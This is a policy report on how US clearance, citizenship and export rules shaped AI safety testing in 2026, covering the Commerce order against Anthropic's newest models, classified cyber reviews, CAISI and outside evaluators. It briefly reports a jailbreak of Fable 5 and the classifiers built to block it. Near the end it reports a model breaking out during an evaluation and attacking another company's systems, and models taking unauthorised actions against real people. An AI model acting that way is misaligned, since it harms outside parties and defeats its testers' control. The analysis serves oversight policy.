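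The table uses one acceptance rate for all citizens, but their willingness to be vetted probably varies. If 70 of the 100 researchers are foreign-born and 30 are non-citizens, then 40 of the 70 citizens were born abroad. These 40 may expect harder questions about relatives overseas, and some Chinese-born scientists remember past investigations of their colleagues. If 70 percent of the US-born citizens accept vetting but only 40 percent of the foreign-born ones do, the team has 37 applicants instead of the 49 it would have at a uniform 70 percent.

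Foreign contacts are common among AI researchers of every background, so questions about them will not affect only people born abroad. CSET found that the leading US researchers, whatever their origin, worked more often with colleagues in China than with those in any other foreign country. The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025) describes a study of the whole field by alphaXiv, a company that helps people follow AI research. The study found that American and Chinese researchers had published together more often since 2018 than those of any other two countries.

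### Whether others could take their place

Researchers who cannot be cleared can still test models for dangers that involve no classified information, and most will probably stay in the country. Sheehan and Zhuang's *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025) traced 100 Chinese-educated researchers who worked at US institutions when they had papers at NeurIPS in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at US institutions, ten had gone to China and three were elsewhere. The 87 were almost evenly split between companies and universities.

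Replacing excluded researchers on classified work means finding citizens with the same skills. New doctoral graduates are one source of recruits. In the 2024 doctorate survey, about 960 graduates across all of computing were citizens or permanent residents, so the number who specialised in AI was smaller. Frontier labs and universities compete for the same people. But some tasks in a testing project don't need a doctorate. A citizen who is a good software engineer can learn to run an existing set of tests, and there are far more engineers than new doctoral graduates.

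Specialists are harder to replace than other staff. Suppose a test depends on four particular people, including the researcher who designed it and the engineer who knows how the model was trained. If 30 percent of the lab's researchers are non-citizens, and citizenship is unrelated to specialty, the chance that all four are citizens is 24 percent. With 50 percent non-citizens it is 6 percent, and with 70 percent it is under 1 percent. A lab with 35 willing citizens could still be unable to run the test as its designers intended. It would then have to train substitutes or have the uncleared specialists prepare the test without seeing the classified part.

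Who a citizenship rule excludes can matter more than how many. Of the ten researchers in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample who moved to China, two founded companies, two took leading roles at large technology firms and five became professors at top universities. One of the founders was Yang Zhilin, whose company Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models. These moves show how much a few people can do, though security rules did not necessarily cause any of them. Recruitment at the top of the industry is similarly concentrated. According to a column reprinted by Magzter, eight of 12 new recruits to Meta's Superintelligence Labs graduated from mainland Chinese universities, but the column did not give their citizenship.

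The rule probably excludes fewer senior researchers than junior ones, because people who have spent 20 years in the United States are more likely to be citizens than those who finished a doctorate three years ago. Founders are a partial exception, since the senior manager of a cleared company must also be cleared. The National Foundation for American Policy found that 42 percent of major US AI companies had a founder who first came to the country as an international student. Many of these founders may have naturalised since, but any who had not would have to hand the senior post to a citizen before their company could do classified work.

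For most labs, the more likely problem is that a citizenship rule separates managers from the people who do the testing. The head of a safety team may be a longtime citizen who can attend a classified briefing on a hostile state's hacking methods. The researcher who wrote the team's hacking tests may be five years into her career, waiting for a green card, and not allowed to hear what the tests should now look for.

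## What happened when foreign staff were barred from two models in June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before any foreign person, including its own foreign staff, could use its two newest models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The department exempted those staff for Mythos 5 after 14 days and dropped the whole requirement four days later.

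The rule came from export law and did not involve security clearances, but it is the closest thing to a direct test of what happens when a lab's foreign researchers lose access. It is a poor test because Anthropic also switched both models off for its customers, and public accounts describe the effect on customers much better than the effect on research.

### The letter of 12 June

According to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, Fable 5 has safeguards against misuse for hacking and other dangerous tasks, and Mythos 5 is the same model with some of those safeguards lifted. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public three days before the order, but only vetted organisations could use Mythos 5.

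Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the order, an "is informed" letter, which the department uses to tell one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Nvidia received such letters in 2025 about sales to China, according to the legal news site Mondaq. They usually concern a few named buyers. This one applied to every foreign person in the world, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Unlike the ordinary deemed-export rules, the letter did not distinguish between countries.

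Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reported that Lutnick threatened Anthropic with criminal and civil penalties if it did not comply. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it received the order at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. The company had less than 90 minutes to act, according to a New York Times report relayed by NDTV. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it turned the two models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

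The order clearly covered staff on work visas, but probably not those with green cards. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) and Just Security both describe it as covering foreign persons, a category that excludes permanent residents. But Anthropic, and later Lutnick in a letter, referred to "foreign national" employees. That phrase could include green-card holders, and a cautious compliance team might have barred them too.

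Nobody has published the number of employees who lost access. *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* (Albergotti, 2026) reports only that many of Anthropic's staff were foreign nationals. *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump* (Rahman) found that the government had approved 219 people for H-1B visas, the main visa for skilled workers, to work at Anthropic between the 2021 and 2026 fiscal years. Some of them may have left or received green cards since, and the count omits people on other visas and staff abroad.

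Press lists of the people affected are also unreliable. Financial Express' *Claude Fable’s Indian origin CTO and CPO legally locked out* named several prominent employees, including a co-leader of the company's research on keeping AI systems under human control, but these were guesses based on their origins and reported visa status. The article also wrongly stated that anyone on an AI project now needed a security clearance.

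### Why the department acted

Reuters and Bloomberg both saw the letter. Reuters reported that Lutnick feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Bloomberg reported that he gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. Both reports could be right if Lutnick named a danger without giving evidence for it.

An unnamed administration official gave Axios a more specific account, saying that another company claimed to have "jailbroken" Mythos, meaning it had got around the model's safeguards. Officials then asked Anthropic to pause the release of its latest models, and sent the letter when that failed. The official expected the restriction to last until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps a few weeks. Other reports identify the company as Amazon. Reddie (2026) wrote in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's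 Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed on a researcher's finding about Fable 5, not Mythos.

Anthropic disputed how serious the finding was. It said the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, mainly asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws. By its account, the technique exposed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. The company called the order a misunderstanding.

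None of these reasons explains why Anthropic's foreign staff had to lose access. Jailbreaks matter because they let outsiders get past the safeguards, but a lab's researchers may already work with versions that have fewer safeguards. The simplest explanation is that export law sorts people by nationality and the department chose the broadest category it had. The department also exempted Anthropic's staff before it restored public access, which suggests that they were not its main concern.

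Some evidence suggests that officials had considered restricting foreign staff before the June letter. One source told CNN that officials preparing the 2 June executive order on reviewing new models had discussed banning foreign nationals from working on such models, but that the idea never reached a draft (Gold, 2026, *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model*). Just Security cites a report in The Information, a technology news outlet, that officials had floated barring foreign employees at US labs from frontier models, and that the industry's objections kept the idea out of the order. Both reports may rely on the same few people, and neither shows that anyone revived the proposal for the June letter.

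### What stopped inside Anthropic

Researchers on work visas could no longer prompt either model, test its safeguards or observe its behaviour on new tasks, though they could still work with Anthropic's other models. Because the licence requirement applied to the models themselves, a colleague with access may have been able to run their tests and share the outputs, unless the outputs were also controlled technology.

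No public account identifies a safety test or research project that stopped. NDTV's summary of the New York Times report describes confusion among staff as managers changed their explanation several times, saying first that foreign companies might get access to the models and later that someone had found a serious security flaw. One employee asked, "Does anyone know what to believe?" The messages quoted in the summary are about customers, the reason for the order and whether the government wanted the company to exist. Staff who talk to reporters may have had those subjects most on their minds, so the lack of messages about research is weak evidence that research carried on as normal.

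Anthropic had been keeping Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to study attempts to misuse the model. Monitoring must have shrunk because the model no longer had customers producing new data, not because of anyone's nationality.

One piece of safety work did go ahead. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* reports that Anthropic blocked most uses of Amazon's technique before Fable 5 returned. It used classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block dangerous requests. Foreign staff needed a licence to use Fable 5 throughout that period, so staff who were not foreign persons probably did the work that required the model. A large lab can therefore finish one urgent, narrow task under a nationality rule, though a small evaluation firm might not have managed it.

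The rule also affected outside testers. Anthropic said UK AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. Most of the institute's staff are foreign persons working abroad, so they would have needed a licence to repeat the work. In the United States, National Law Review warned companies that the rule could extend to foreign employees and contractors who used the models through their employer's software. A nonprofit that studied Fable 5 would have had to keep its visa holders away from the model even if Anthropic had left it running. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, argues that independent evaluators will need more access as models become more capable, and that they already lack an agreed standard for how much is enough.

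### The talks and the lifting

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, according to Fortune (2026), and they met Commerce officials on Monday 15 June. The company was already in a separate dispute with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply-chain risk after Anthropic insisted on limits to military use of its models. More than 150 cybersecurity experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

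On 26 June Lutnick wrote to the company again, citing "significant progress" in the talks. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) described the talks as intense and daily. The letter ended the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for Anthropic's foreign employees, and for more than 100 US institutions and their foreign employees. UK AISI, as a British body, would not have been among those institutions.

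The letter did not mention Fable 5. So for the next four days, a foreign researcher at Anthropic could use the version with fewer safeguards but apparently still needed a licence for Fable 5, the version built for the public. The omission was probably a drafting mistake, but it would have been an obstacle to anyone whose job was to test Fable 5's safeguards.

The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, give the government more early access to models that could affect national security, and share information about jailbreaks and misuse. Public reports of the deal mention no condition about the nationality of Anthropic's staff.

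The ban also caused concern at rival labs. The headline of The Information's *Anthropic Ban Stirs Concerns at OpenAI and Beyond* refers to fears of a crackdown on foreign AI talent. On 26 June OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model to a few government-approved partners. Mayer Brown, which does not name OpenAI, says the developer limited the release at the government's request and called the arrangement a short-term step. The restriction applied to customers, so it is not evidence that OpenAI moved foreign staff off the model.

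### Licences and technology control plans

Labs can prepare for this kind of rule in a way that they cannot prepare for clearances. Defence contractors, chipmakers and universities have long used technology control plans, which are written procedures for who may see controlled technology and under what conditions. Just Security lists the elements that BIS looks for in a plan:

- commitment from management
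- physical security
- information security
- screening of staff
- training
- regular self-evaluation

An AI lab would have to adapt the usual plan. Other companies record who opened which file, but a model can produce controlled information that is in no file. Just Security therefore recommends that labs log employees' prompts to internal models and the models' outputs. Most employees would never need controlled information, so the plan would restrict only a small number of roles. Roles with more sensitive access would require more vetting.

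Someone in one of those roles may still need a licence. Each application covers one foreign person and includes a résumé, which officials check for signs that the person might pass the technology on. They can make approval depend on the safeguards in the company's plan. Until they decide, the employee must stay away from the controlled work. For some technology, exceptions allow people from partner countries to work without a licence, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals.

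This system works when a few people need licences, but it would have worked badly under the June order, which required a licence for every foreign person who used the models. If all 219 people in the H-1B count still worked at Anthropic on those visas and needed the models, the company would have had to file 219 applications, plus more for staff on other visas and staff abroad. A lab that needed licences only for the foreign members of a six-person chemical weapons testing team might have to file two or three.

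Arms-export rules are harder to plan for because a lab cannot always know beforehand whether a model's answer will fall under the Commerce Department's rules or under ITAR, for which the State Department's policy is to refuse Chinese nationals a licence. If a Chinese researcher on a work visa tests whether an unreleased model will refuse to help with a nerve agent, and it answers in useful detail, the company may have exported military data to China without a licence, and nobody could have approved the export in advance. Just Security therefore recommends keeping such employees out of these tests, but not away from the models in general.

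That exclusion would especially affect safety work, because a safety tester may ask a model about nerve agents every day, while someone training it to write better code has no reason to. A Chinese researcher could still design the tests, build the software that runs them and study results on harmless topics. But American colleagues would have to run the weapons questions and read the answers, which would make it harder for her to find mistakes in her tests.

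### What 18 days can show about a lasting rule

The June order shows that the government can cut off a lab's foreign staff from a model in one evening, and that the lab will comply. It shows much less about the quality of safety work without them. The public could not use the models either, so a reduced team did not have to monitor a live product. Everyone also knew that talks were under way, and a researcher who expects to regain access within weeks will postpone her experiment or work on another model. If she expected never to regain it, her manager would have to train someone else, and she might look for another job.

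Two weeks is also too short for most people to change jobs or countries, so even a full record of departures in June would be weak evidence of what a permanent rule would do. Recruitment would change even more slowly. The best evidence of a longer effect comes from Anthropic, which warned in an October 2026 filing for its planned share sale that the government might take "targeted immigration or visa actions" against its staff because of its public positions on AI. It added that immigration limits could make it harder to recruit and keep skilled people. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic warns Trump administration could target company employees' visas* notes that the filing does not show that any such action has begun. Companies list many risks in these documents, including some that never happen.

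A clearance requirement would affect different people than the June order did. Suppose a lab's researchers are 70 citizens, 10 green card holders and 20 other non-citizens. An order like the one in June would immediately cut the 20 off from the model, but not the other 80. A clearance requirement would exclude all 30 non-citizens from the classified work. Citizens without clearances would have to agree to vetting and then wait, so at first only those who already had clearances could start.

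The export order was harsher than classification in one respect, because it stopped foreign staff from using the models for anything, including work with no connection to secrets. If the government classified only the threat information that went into a test, the 30 non-citizens could still use the model for everything else. But the June order did not make anything secret, so staff who lost access were not bound by a government nondisclosure agreement and could return without an investigation once the department lifted the order.

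When the department lifted the order, no court had decided whether the government could make such an order permanent. BIS had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown notes that a bill in Congress would give the bureau power over remote access, which implies that the bill's supporters think the bureau lacks that power now. The letter also relied on a rule about military intelligence users in particular countries to restrict people from every country. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued to overturn the order, but a judge may have nothing left to decide now that it has been lifted.

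These objections apply more strongly to some foreign staff than to others. A researcher who only types questions into a model is in much the same position as a remote customer, but an engineer who handles its source code receives what export law has traditionally covered. A narrower rule, covering only code and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), would be easier to defend in court and would bar fewer people. Most safety testers could keep working under it, since they can do many of their tests by asking the model questions.

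The department's decision to lift the order applied only to the two Anthropic models, and the department could send any lab a similar letter about its next model. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish a general control with technical thresholds, so that labs could see in advance which models would need licences and apply before a launch. Anthropic has changed its privacy policy so that it may collect users' citizenship and nationality, according to Mondaq. If another letter comes and Anthropic can identify its American users, it may be able to keep the model running for them, but its foreign staff would lose access.

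## Who took part when US model reviews became classified

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, created a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. Ten days later, the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models through an export order. The executive order contains no rule about clearances or citizenship, but the ordinary rules for classified information apply to anyone who works on the tests. It is therefore better evidence than the export order of how a clearance requirement affects oversight. However, officials have disclosed almost nothing about who works on the tests, and most public information comes from anonymous sources who told reporters about meetings with companies.

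### What the order set up

The White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave three officials 60 days to develop the tests and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They were the Treasury Secretary, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and cybersecurity, and the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks. The NSA director decides which models qualify after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA's director and others. The threshold is classified too, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

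The same officials had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A company can ask whether a model it is building is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and help choose those partners. The order rules out any compulsory licence. An earlier draft reportedly had a 90-day review (Gizmodo, *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*).

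Treasury also had to form a clearinghouse where AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure could work together to find software vulnerabilities and release patches. CISA's tasks included helping rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models in some cases. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, only had to be available for consultation on the tests and the framework, through the director of its standards agency, NIST.

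The three lead agencies differ in how well equipped they are to test models. *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from Horizon, which places technical experts in government, describes the NSA as having one of the government's deepest pools of cyber talent. Treasury was new to AI policy, and CISA had lost about a third of its staff in a year. The NSA has therefore probably done most of the technical work.

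The 60-day deadline also limited who could design the tests. A contractor who applied for a Top Secret clearance on the day Trump signed the order and waited the average time would receive it on 31 January 2027, six months after the deadline. The order does not specify a level of classification, but even a Secret clearance would take until mid-December. Unless officials granted temporary access, the first designers must already have held clearances. The same is true of the reviewers, because the average wait for a Top Secret clearance is eight times as long as the 30-day review.

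The classified process covers only cyber abilities. The order does not directly disadvantage researchers who study whether models deceive their users or could help someone make a biological weapon. Officials could later extend the approach to those subjects, but the order does not require it.

### Which companies saw the framework

Axios reported on 3 August that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft of the framework before the deadline. The White House then invited companies to a staff-level meeting on 4 August. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and "a variety of smaller companies" among those present. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) adds Google, but one of Nolan's sources said only a handful of companies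 were in the briefing room. Both accounts rely on unnamed people, so it is unclear how many smaller companies took part.

Companies not invited to the meeting did not learn what the framework contained, and those that attended could not keep a copy. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 9 September that the White House did not let attendees scan or photograph the document, so they relied largely on memory. The White House had still not released it the next day, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

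The order classifies the tests but not the framework, so clearances do not explain who saw the framework. A White House official told Axios that the administration would not necessarily "broadcast" something to everyone just because it was unclassified. A cleared scientist at a nonprofit had no more right to read the framework than an uncleared one, and an uncleared Nvidia employee could read it if the White House invited her. The guest list is good evidence that officials preferred to deal with large companies, but it shows little about the effect of clearance rules.

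Sources who described parts of the framework to reporters said it applies to closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August reports that neither condition is clearly defined. Officials from various parts of the administration would carry out the review. In September, companies were still asking who would have access to the models.

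One reported term could limit safety researchers' access to models inside their own labs. During the 30-day review, the models would stay in high-security environments with detailed access logs, and "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan takes "employees" to mean the company's own staff. If she is right, a lab would have to choose which staff could use a model in the last weeks before release, because officials asked companies to submit models that were close to ready. Safety testers would compete for access with the engineers preparing the launch. None of the published accounts links these limits to clearance or nationality.

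### What CAISI's testers can still do

CAISI's civilian staff were already involved in classified testing of AI models before the order. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allowed testing in classified environments, and evaluators from other parts of government could take part. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with their safeguards reduced or removed.

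The order gave agencies other than CAISI the lead on cyber testing. Some officials thought it gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, according to Gizmodo's summary of a Wall Street Journal report. OpenAI and others in the industry argued for keeping evaluations in a civilian agency. CAISI still works with the NSA's AI Security Center on evaluations, according to Horizon. Nobody has published how many CAISI staff hold clearances, so it is impossible to say how many could work on the NSA's tests.

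CAISI's official remit is now mostly the unclassified part of the work. NIST has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). On its page for the centre, NIST gives it the job of leading "unclassified evaluations" of cyber, biological and chemical risks and coordinating with defence and intelligence agencies. Uncleared staff can still do much of this.

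It is less clear whether they can publish the results. The Wall Street Journal reported on 9 June that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. Senator Budd's office (2026) cited that report in a letter asking the White House to let CAISI publish its research where possible. In November, the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported that the centre had stopped publishing research.

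The halt was not immediate or complete. CAISI (2026) finished an assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on 8 July. The full report includes a company valuation from 17 July, so it was published on or after that date. CAISI also released a preliminary assessment of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, in July, made jointly with UK AISI. Anyone can download either model, so keeping the results secret would have protected little. The instruction may have applied only to American models, or officials may have approved exceptions for Chinese ones. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained in August that CAISI had also stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models.

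Classification explains only part of CAISI's decline. The Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The administration fired one director within days of hiring him in April, his replacement resigned in July, and some staff have also left. Any of these problems could make a researcher reluctant to join, even if the work needed no clearance. According to two former officials, the administration asked the centre in the autumn to report informally to a White House office.

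### Nonprofits, universities and foreign institutes

No public account mentions a nonprofit evaluator, university group or foreign institute taking part in the classified tests or the talks on the framework. This is weak evidence that none took part, because the White House has not published a list of participants and an outside expert with a clearance could have advised in secret. It is stronger evidence that the administration did not set out to include them, because companies that took part spoke to reporters and nobody mentioned such groups.

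The order allows officials to share assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate", but does not make clear who decides. Senator Budd read it as giving that decision to the NSA director. A university researcher would still need a sponsor and a clearance to see a classified assessment.

Outsiders could also get access to a model as "trusted partners". Under the order, their early access is meant to promote secure innovation and strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. A bank that wants to find security flaws in its own software fits that purpose better than a nonprofit that wants to check the developer's safety claims. Trusted partners would receive the model only after the government's own access period. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether foreign governments would qualify. The European Union declined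 to comment, and Britain did not respond.

Foreign testers kept some access outside the programme and could study the same kind of ability in the same models as the classified tests. In July, a month after Trump signed the order, UK AISI ran cyber evaluations of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with important safeguards switched off. A permanent export rule like the one in June could have stopped the labs from giving this access.

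Two government plans might bring in more outsiders. A national security memorandum issued alongside the order calls for an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve", a vetted pool of outside experts whom agencies could call on. In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. He promised that it would consult public interest groups, religious organisations and others, as well as AI companies, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026) reported that the Force had begun work by mid-October. People can be consulted without a clearance, but consultation does not give them access to a model or a test. As Director of National Intelligence, Clayton also sets the criteria for clearances, so he has more power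 than most officials to change who can take part.

### The argument over secret tests

The administration has not publicly explained why it kept the framework private. Forlini found it unclear whether the motive was national security, avoiding input from outside researchers, or something else. Semafor's *View*, an opinion column, defends the secrecy, arguing that the real use of the reviews is to give the government early notice of what new models can do. That knowledge could help with both cyberattacks and defence, so a government would want to keep it private.

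A published threshold could help attackers by showing which hacking skills worry officials and perhaps which weaknesses defenders have yet to fix. A developer could also train a model to score just below the line. These are good reasons to hide the test questions and the exact threshold, but much weaker reasons to hide the names of the reviewing agencies or the procedure for choosing trusted partners, which an attacker could hardly use.

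Critics object that outsiders cannot check classified tests. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, said the public "can't scrutinize the quality or the relevance of the benchmarks" and could not see who was shaping the framework. In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) called for verifiable evidence in place of "institutional faith". Congresswoman Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill for civilian-led oversight of frontier models, said the work should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus".

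AI tests are easy to get wrong. Sayash Kapoor, an academic who studies how to evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press that a test that checks only whether an agent booked the right flight can miss a serious mistake it made along the way. Outside researchers often find such flaws by reading a published test and trying it themselves. If the test is classified, only people with a clearance and a need to know can do that.

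The government could answer part of the objection by giving security clearances to a panel of independent reviewers, who could examine the questions and report publicly on whether the method was sound, without revealing the threshold. But the government would choose the reviewers, and they would all have to be citizens willing to accept vetting. Semafor's columnist, who was less concerned about the secrecy, also wrote that there was far more knowledge of AI safety in the private sector than in government. If so, a test that only government staff can examine excludes most of the people able to improve it.

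Cyber findings do not all need the same level of secrecy, and the assessment of Kimi K3 suggests a compromise. CAISI and UK AISI reported that the model's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits, programs that take advantage of security flaws. They could report this without publishing instructions for an attack. The same approach might not work for an unreleased American model, because its developer may object to publicity and the government may want time to prepare its defences.

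### Outside evaluators and auditors in the autumn

In September 2026 the labs opened two other routes for outsiders. The first was for embedded evaluators, people from independent organisations who work inside the company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged on 12 September to host them, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. By 19 November OpenAI had what Zvi, in his weekly newsletter *AI #195*, called "somewhat embedded evaluators".

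The second route came from the accord that Trump and six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September. The companies promised to work with external auditors, set up internal teams to monitor their models and create an independent committee to oversee those teams. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech news report, gives the deadlines as the end of 2026 for hiring the auditors and 31 January 2027 for the committee's first meeting. Trump called the accord morally binding, but the companies face no legal penalty for breaking it.

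Published accounts of the pledge and the accord mention no clearance requirement. Neither needs one in principle, because a private company can show its own unclassified model to anyone, subject to export law. New clearances would also be hard to obtain in time for the audits, because the companies had 93 days from signing the accord to hire the auditors, less than half the average wait for a Top Secret clearance.

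| Route | Who takes part, as far as is known | What they examine | Is a clearance needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified cyber tests | NSA, Treasury and CISA, with others "as appropriate" | Models' hacking abilities | Yes |
| Framework review | Officials from several agencies | Unreleased closed models, for up to 30 days | For the classified tests; otherwise unknown |
| CAISI evaluations | Civilian staff and evaluators from other agencies | American and foreign models | Only for classified work |
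| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders hosted by a lab | The lab's models and safety practices | None reported |
| Accord auditors | Outsiders hired by the signatories | Models' safety and the labs' controls | None reported |

The open routes let uncleared and foreign researchers do serious oversight, but the labs control them. The Associated Press notes that companies can limit outside evaluators' access and do without their evaluations. An NSA reviewer doesn't depend on the company for her job, although the company's participation is voluntary. A lab could also set its own nationality rules for outside researchers, or have to if the Commerce Department sent it another letter like the one in June.

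Opening a model to more testers also creates security risks. According to a report in The Information that Nolan summarises, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 gained internet access during a cyber evaluation in the summer because of a setup error by Irregular, an outside testing company, and then broke into another company's systems. In UK AISI's July tests, the two American models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. These cases support stricter rules for test computers and networks, but they are weak arguments for clearances, because a background investigation would not reveal that a tester had left a machine connected to the internet.

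Embedded evaluators and auditors also cannot see the government's classified results. Suppose an evaluator inside OpenAI concludes that a new model is poor at hacking, but the NSA director designates it a covered frontier model. The evaluator may have missed something, or the NSA's test may be faulty. Without a clearance and a need to know, she cannot compare the two tests.

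## How staff at AI companies are being cleared and vetted

AI companies have taken two approaches to safety work that involves classified information. In Anthropic's nuclear testing, government staff kept the classified information and gave the company's engineers only what they needed to build a safeguard. OpenAI has promised to assign its own cleared engineers and safety researchers to such work. Most of the evidence on either approach comes from company statements, job advertisements and press reports, which show more about the companies' plans than about the results. Neither company's statements include the number of its safety staff who hold clearances.

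### Anthropic's nuclear filter

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency responsible for US nuclear weapons, started testing Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). NNSA experts tried to get the model to reveal information that could help someone build a nuclear weapon. Anthropic believed this was the first time a frontier model had been used in a top secret environment.

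Engineers without a clearance often cannot tell whether a model's answer about weapons is dangerous or only sounds dangerous. Experts at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) could tell, but they could not explain all their reasons to Anthropic's engineers. According to Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, the two sides worked around this with a list of indicators, which NNSA gave the company after a year of testing. The indicators distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Officials wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's team to read it.

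Anthropic's policy and safeguards staff turned the list into a classifier that works much like a spam filter. The company did not want to hand over its users' chats for testing, so the staff used example prompts from NNSA to generate a larger artificial set, which FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts at more than 300. NNSA checked the classifier's labels, Anthropic's staff adjusted it, and the two sides repeated the cycle.

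In this test the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the weapons prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2 percent of all prompts correctly. These figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were about weapons, which leaves about 80 harmless ones in a set of 300. That is a small sample for measuring false alarms, because a classifier that wrongly flagged almost 4 percent of harmless nuclear conversations would still make no mistakes on 80 of them about one time in 20.

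Anthropic then ran the classifier on part of Claude's real traffic, where it flagged some harmless chats about Middle East news involving nuclear weapons. Another tool, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly labelled them harmless. The classifier also flagged dangerous prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running.

The case is good evidence that uncleared engineers can build a useful filter without seeing the secrets behind it. Its main weakness is that the engineers cannot judge what the list leaves out, though this is an inference from the arrangement and Anthropic reports no such problem. If NNSA's testers found a route to a dangerous answer that they could not describe at the lower classification level, the list would not cover it, and Anthropic would depend on NNSA to notice the gap.

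The process was also slow. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (August 2025) reported the classifier 16 months after testing began. The delay matters less than it would for a test of one model, because a filter that reads conversations can probably be reused with the next model. The method may work less well for hacking, because attackers change their techniques much faster than the physics of a bomb changes. Officials would have to keep rewriting the list. Anthropic offered to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could work with NNSA too.

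### OpenAI's cleared staff at the Pentagon

On 27 February 2026 OpenAI agreed to let the Pentagon run its models on classified networks. Sam Altman told employees that afternoon that an agreement might be coming, Goldman (2026) reported in *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon*. President Trump had ordered an end to Anthropic's government contracts hours before. Anthropic had been ahead until then, since Claude was the first commercial language model authorised for classified networks, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*.

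In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI promises that engineers with security clearances will work alongside the Pentagon, with "cleared safety and alignment researchers in the loop". The agreement bars the Pentagon from using OpenAI's models for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons or to make high-stakes decisions automatically. OpenAI says it can check that these limits are followed because the models run only in the cloud, where it operates and updates its own safety filters.

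OpenAI does not explain what "in the loop" involves. It could mean researchers reading flagged conversations every day, or a few attending a meeting each quarter. The statement gives no numbers and does not describe what the researchers may see or what happens if they object. An update on 2 March ruled out use by the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, without a new agreement, so at that point the promise did not cover the NSA, which now takes part in the classified cyber tests.

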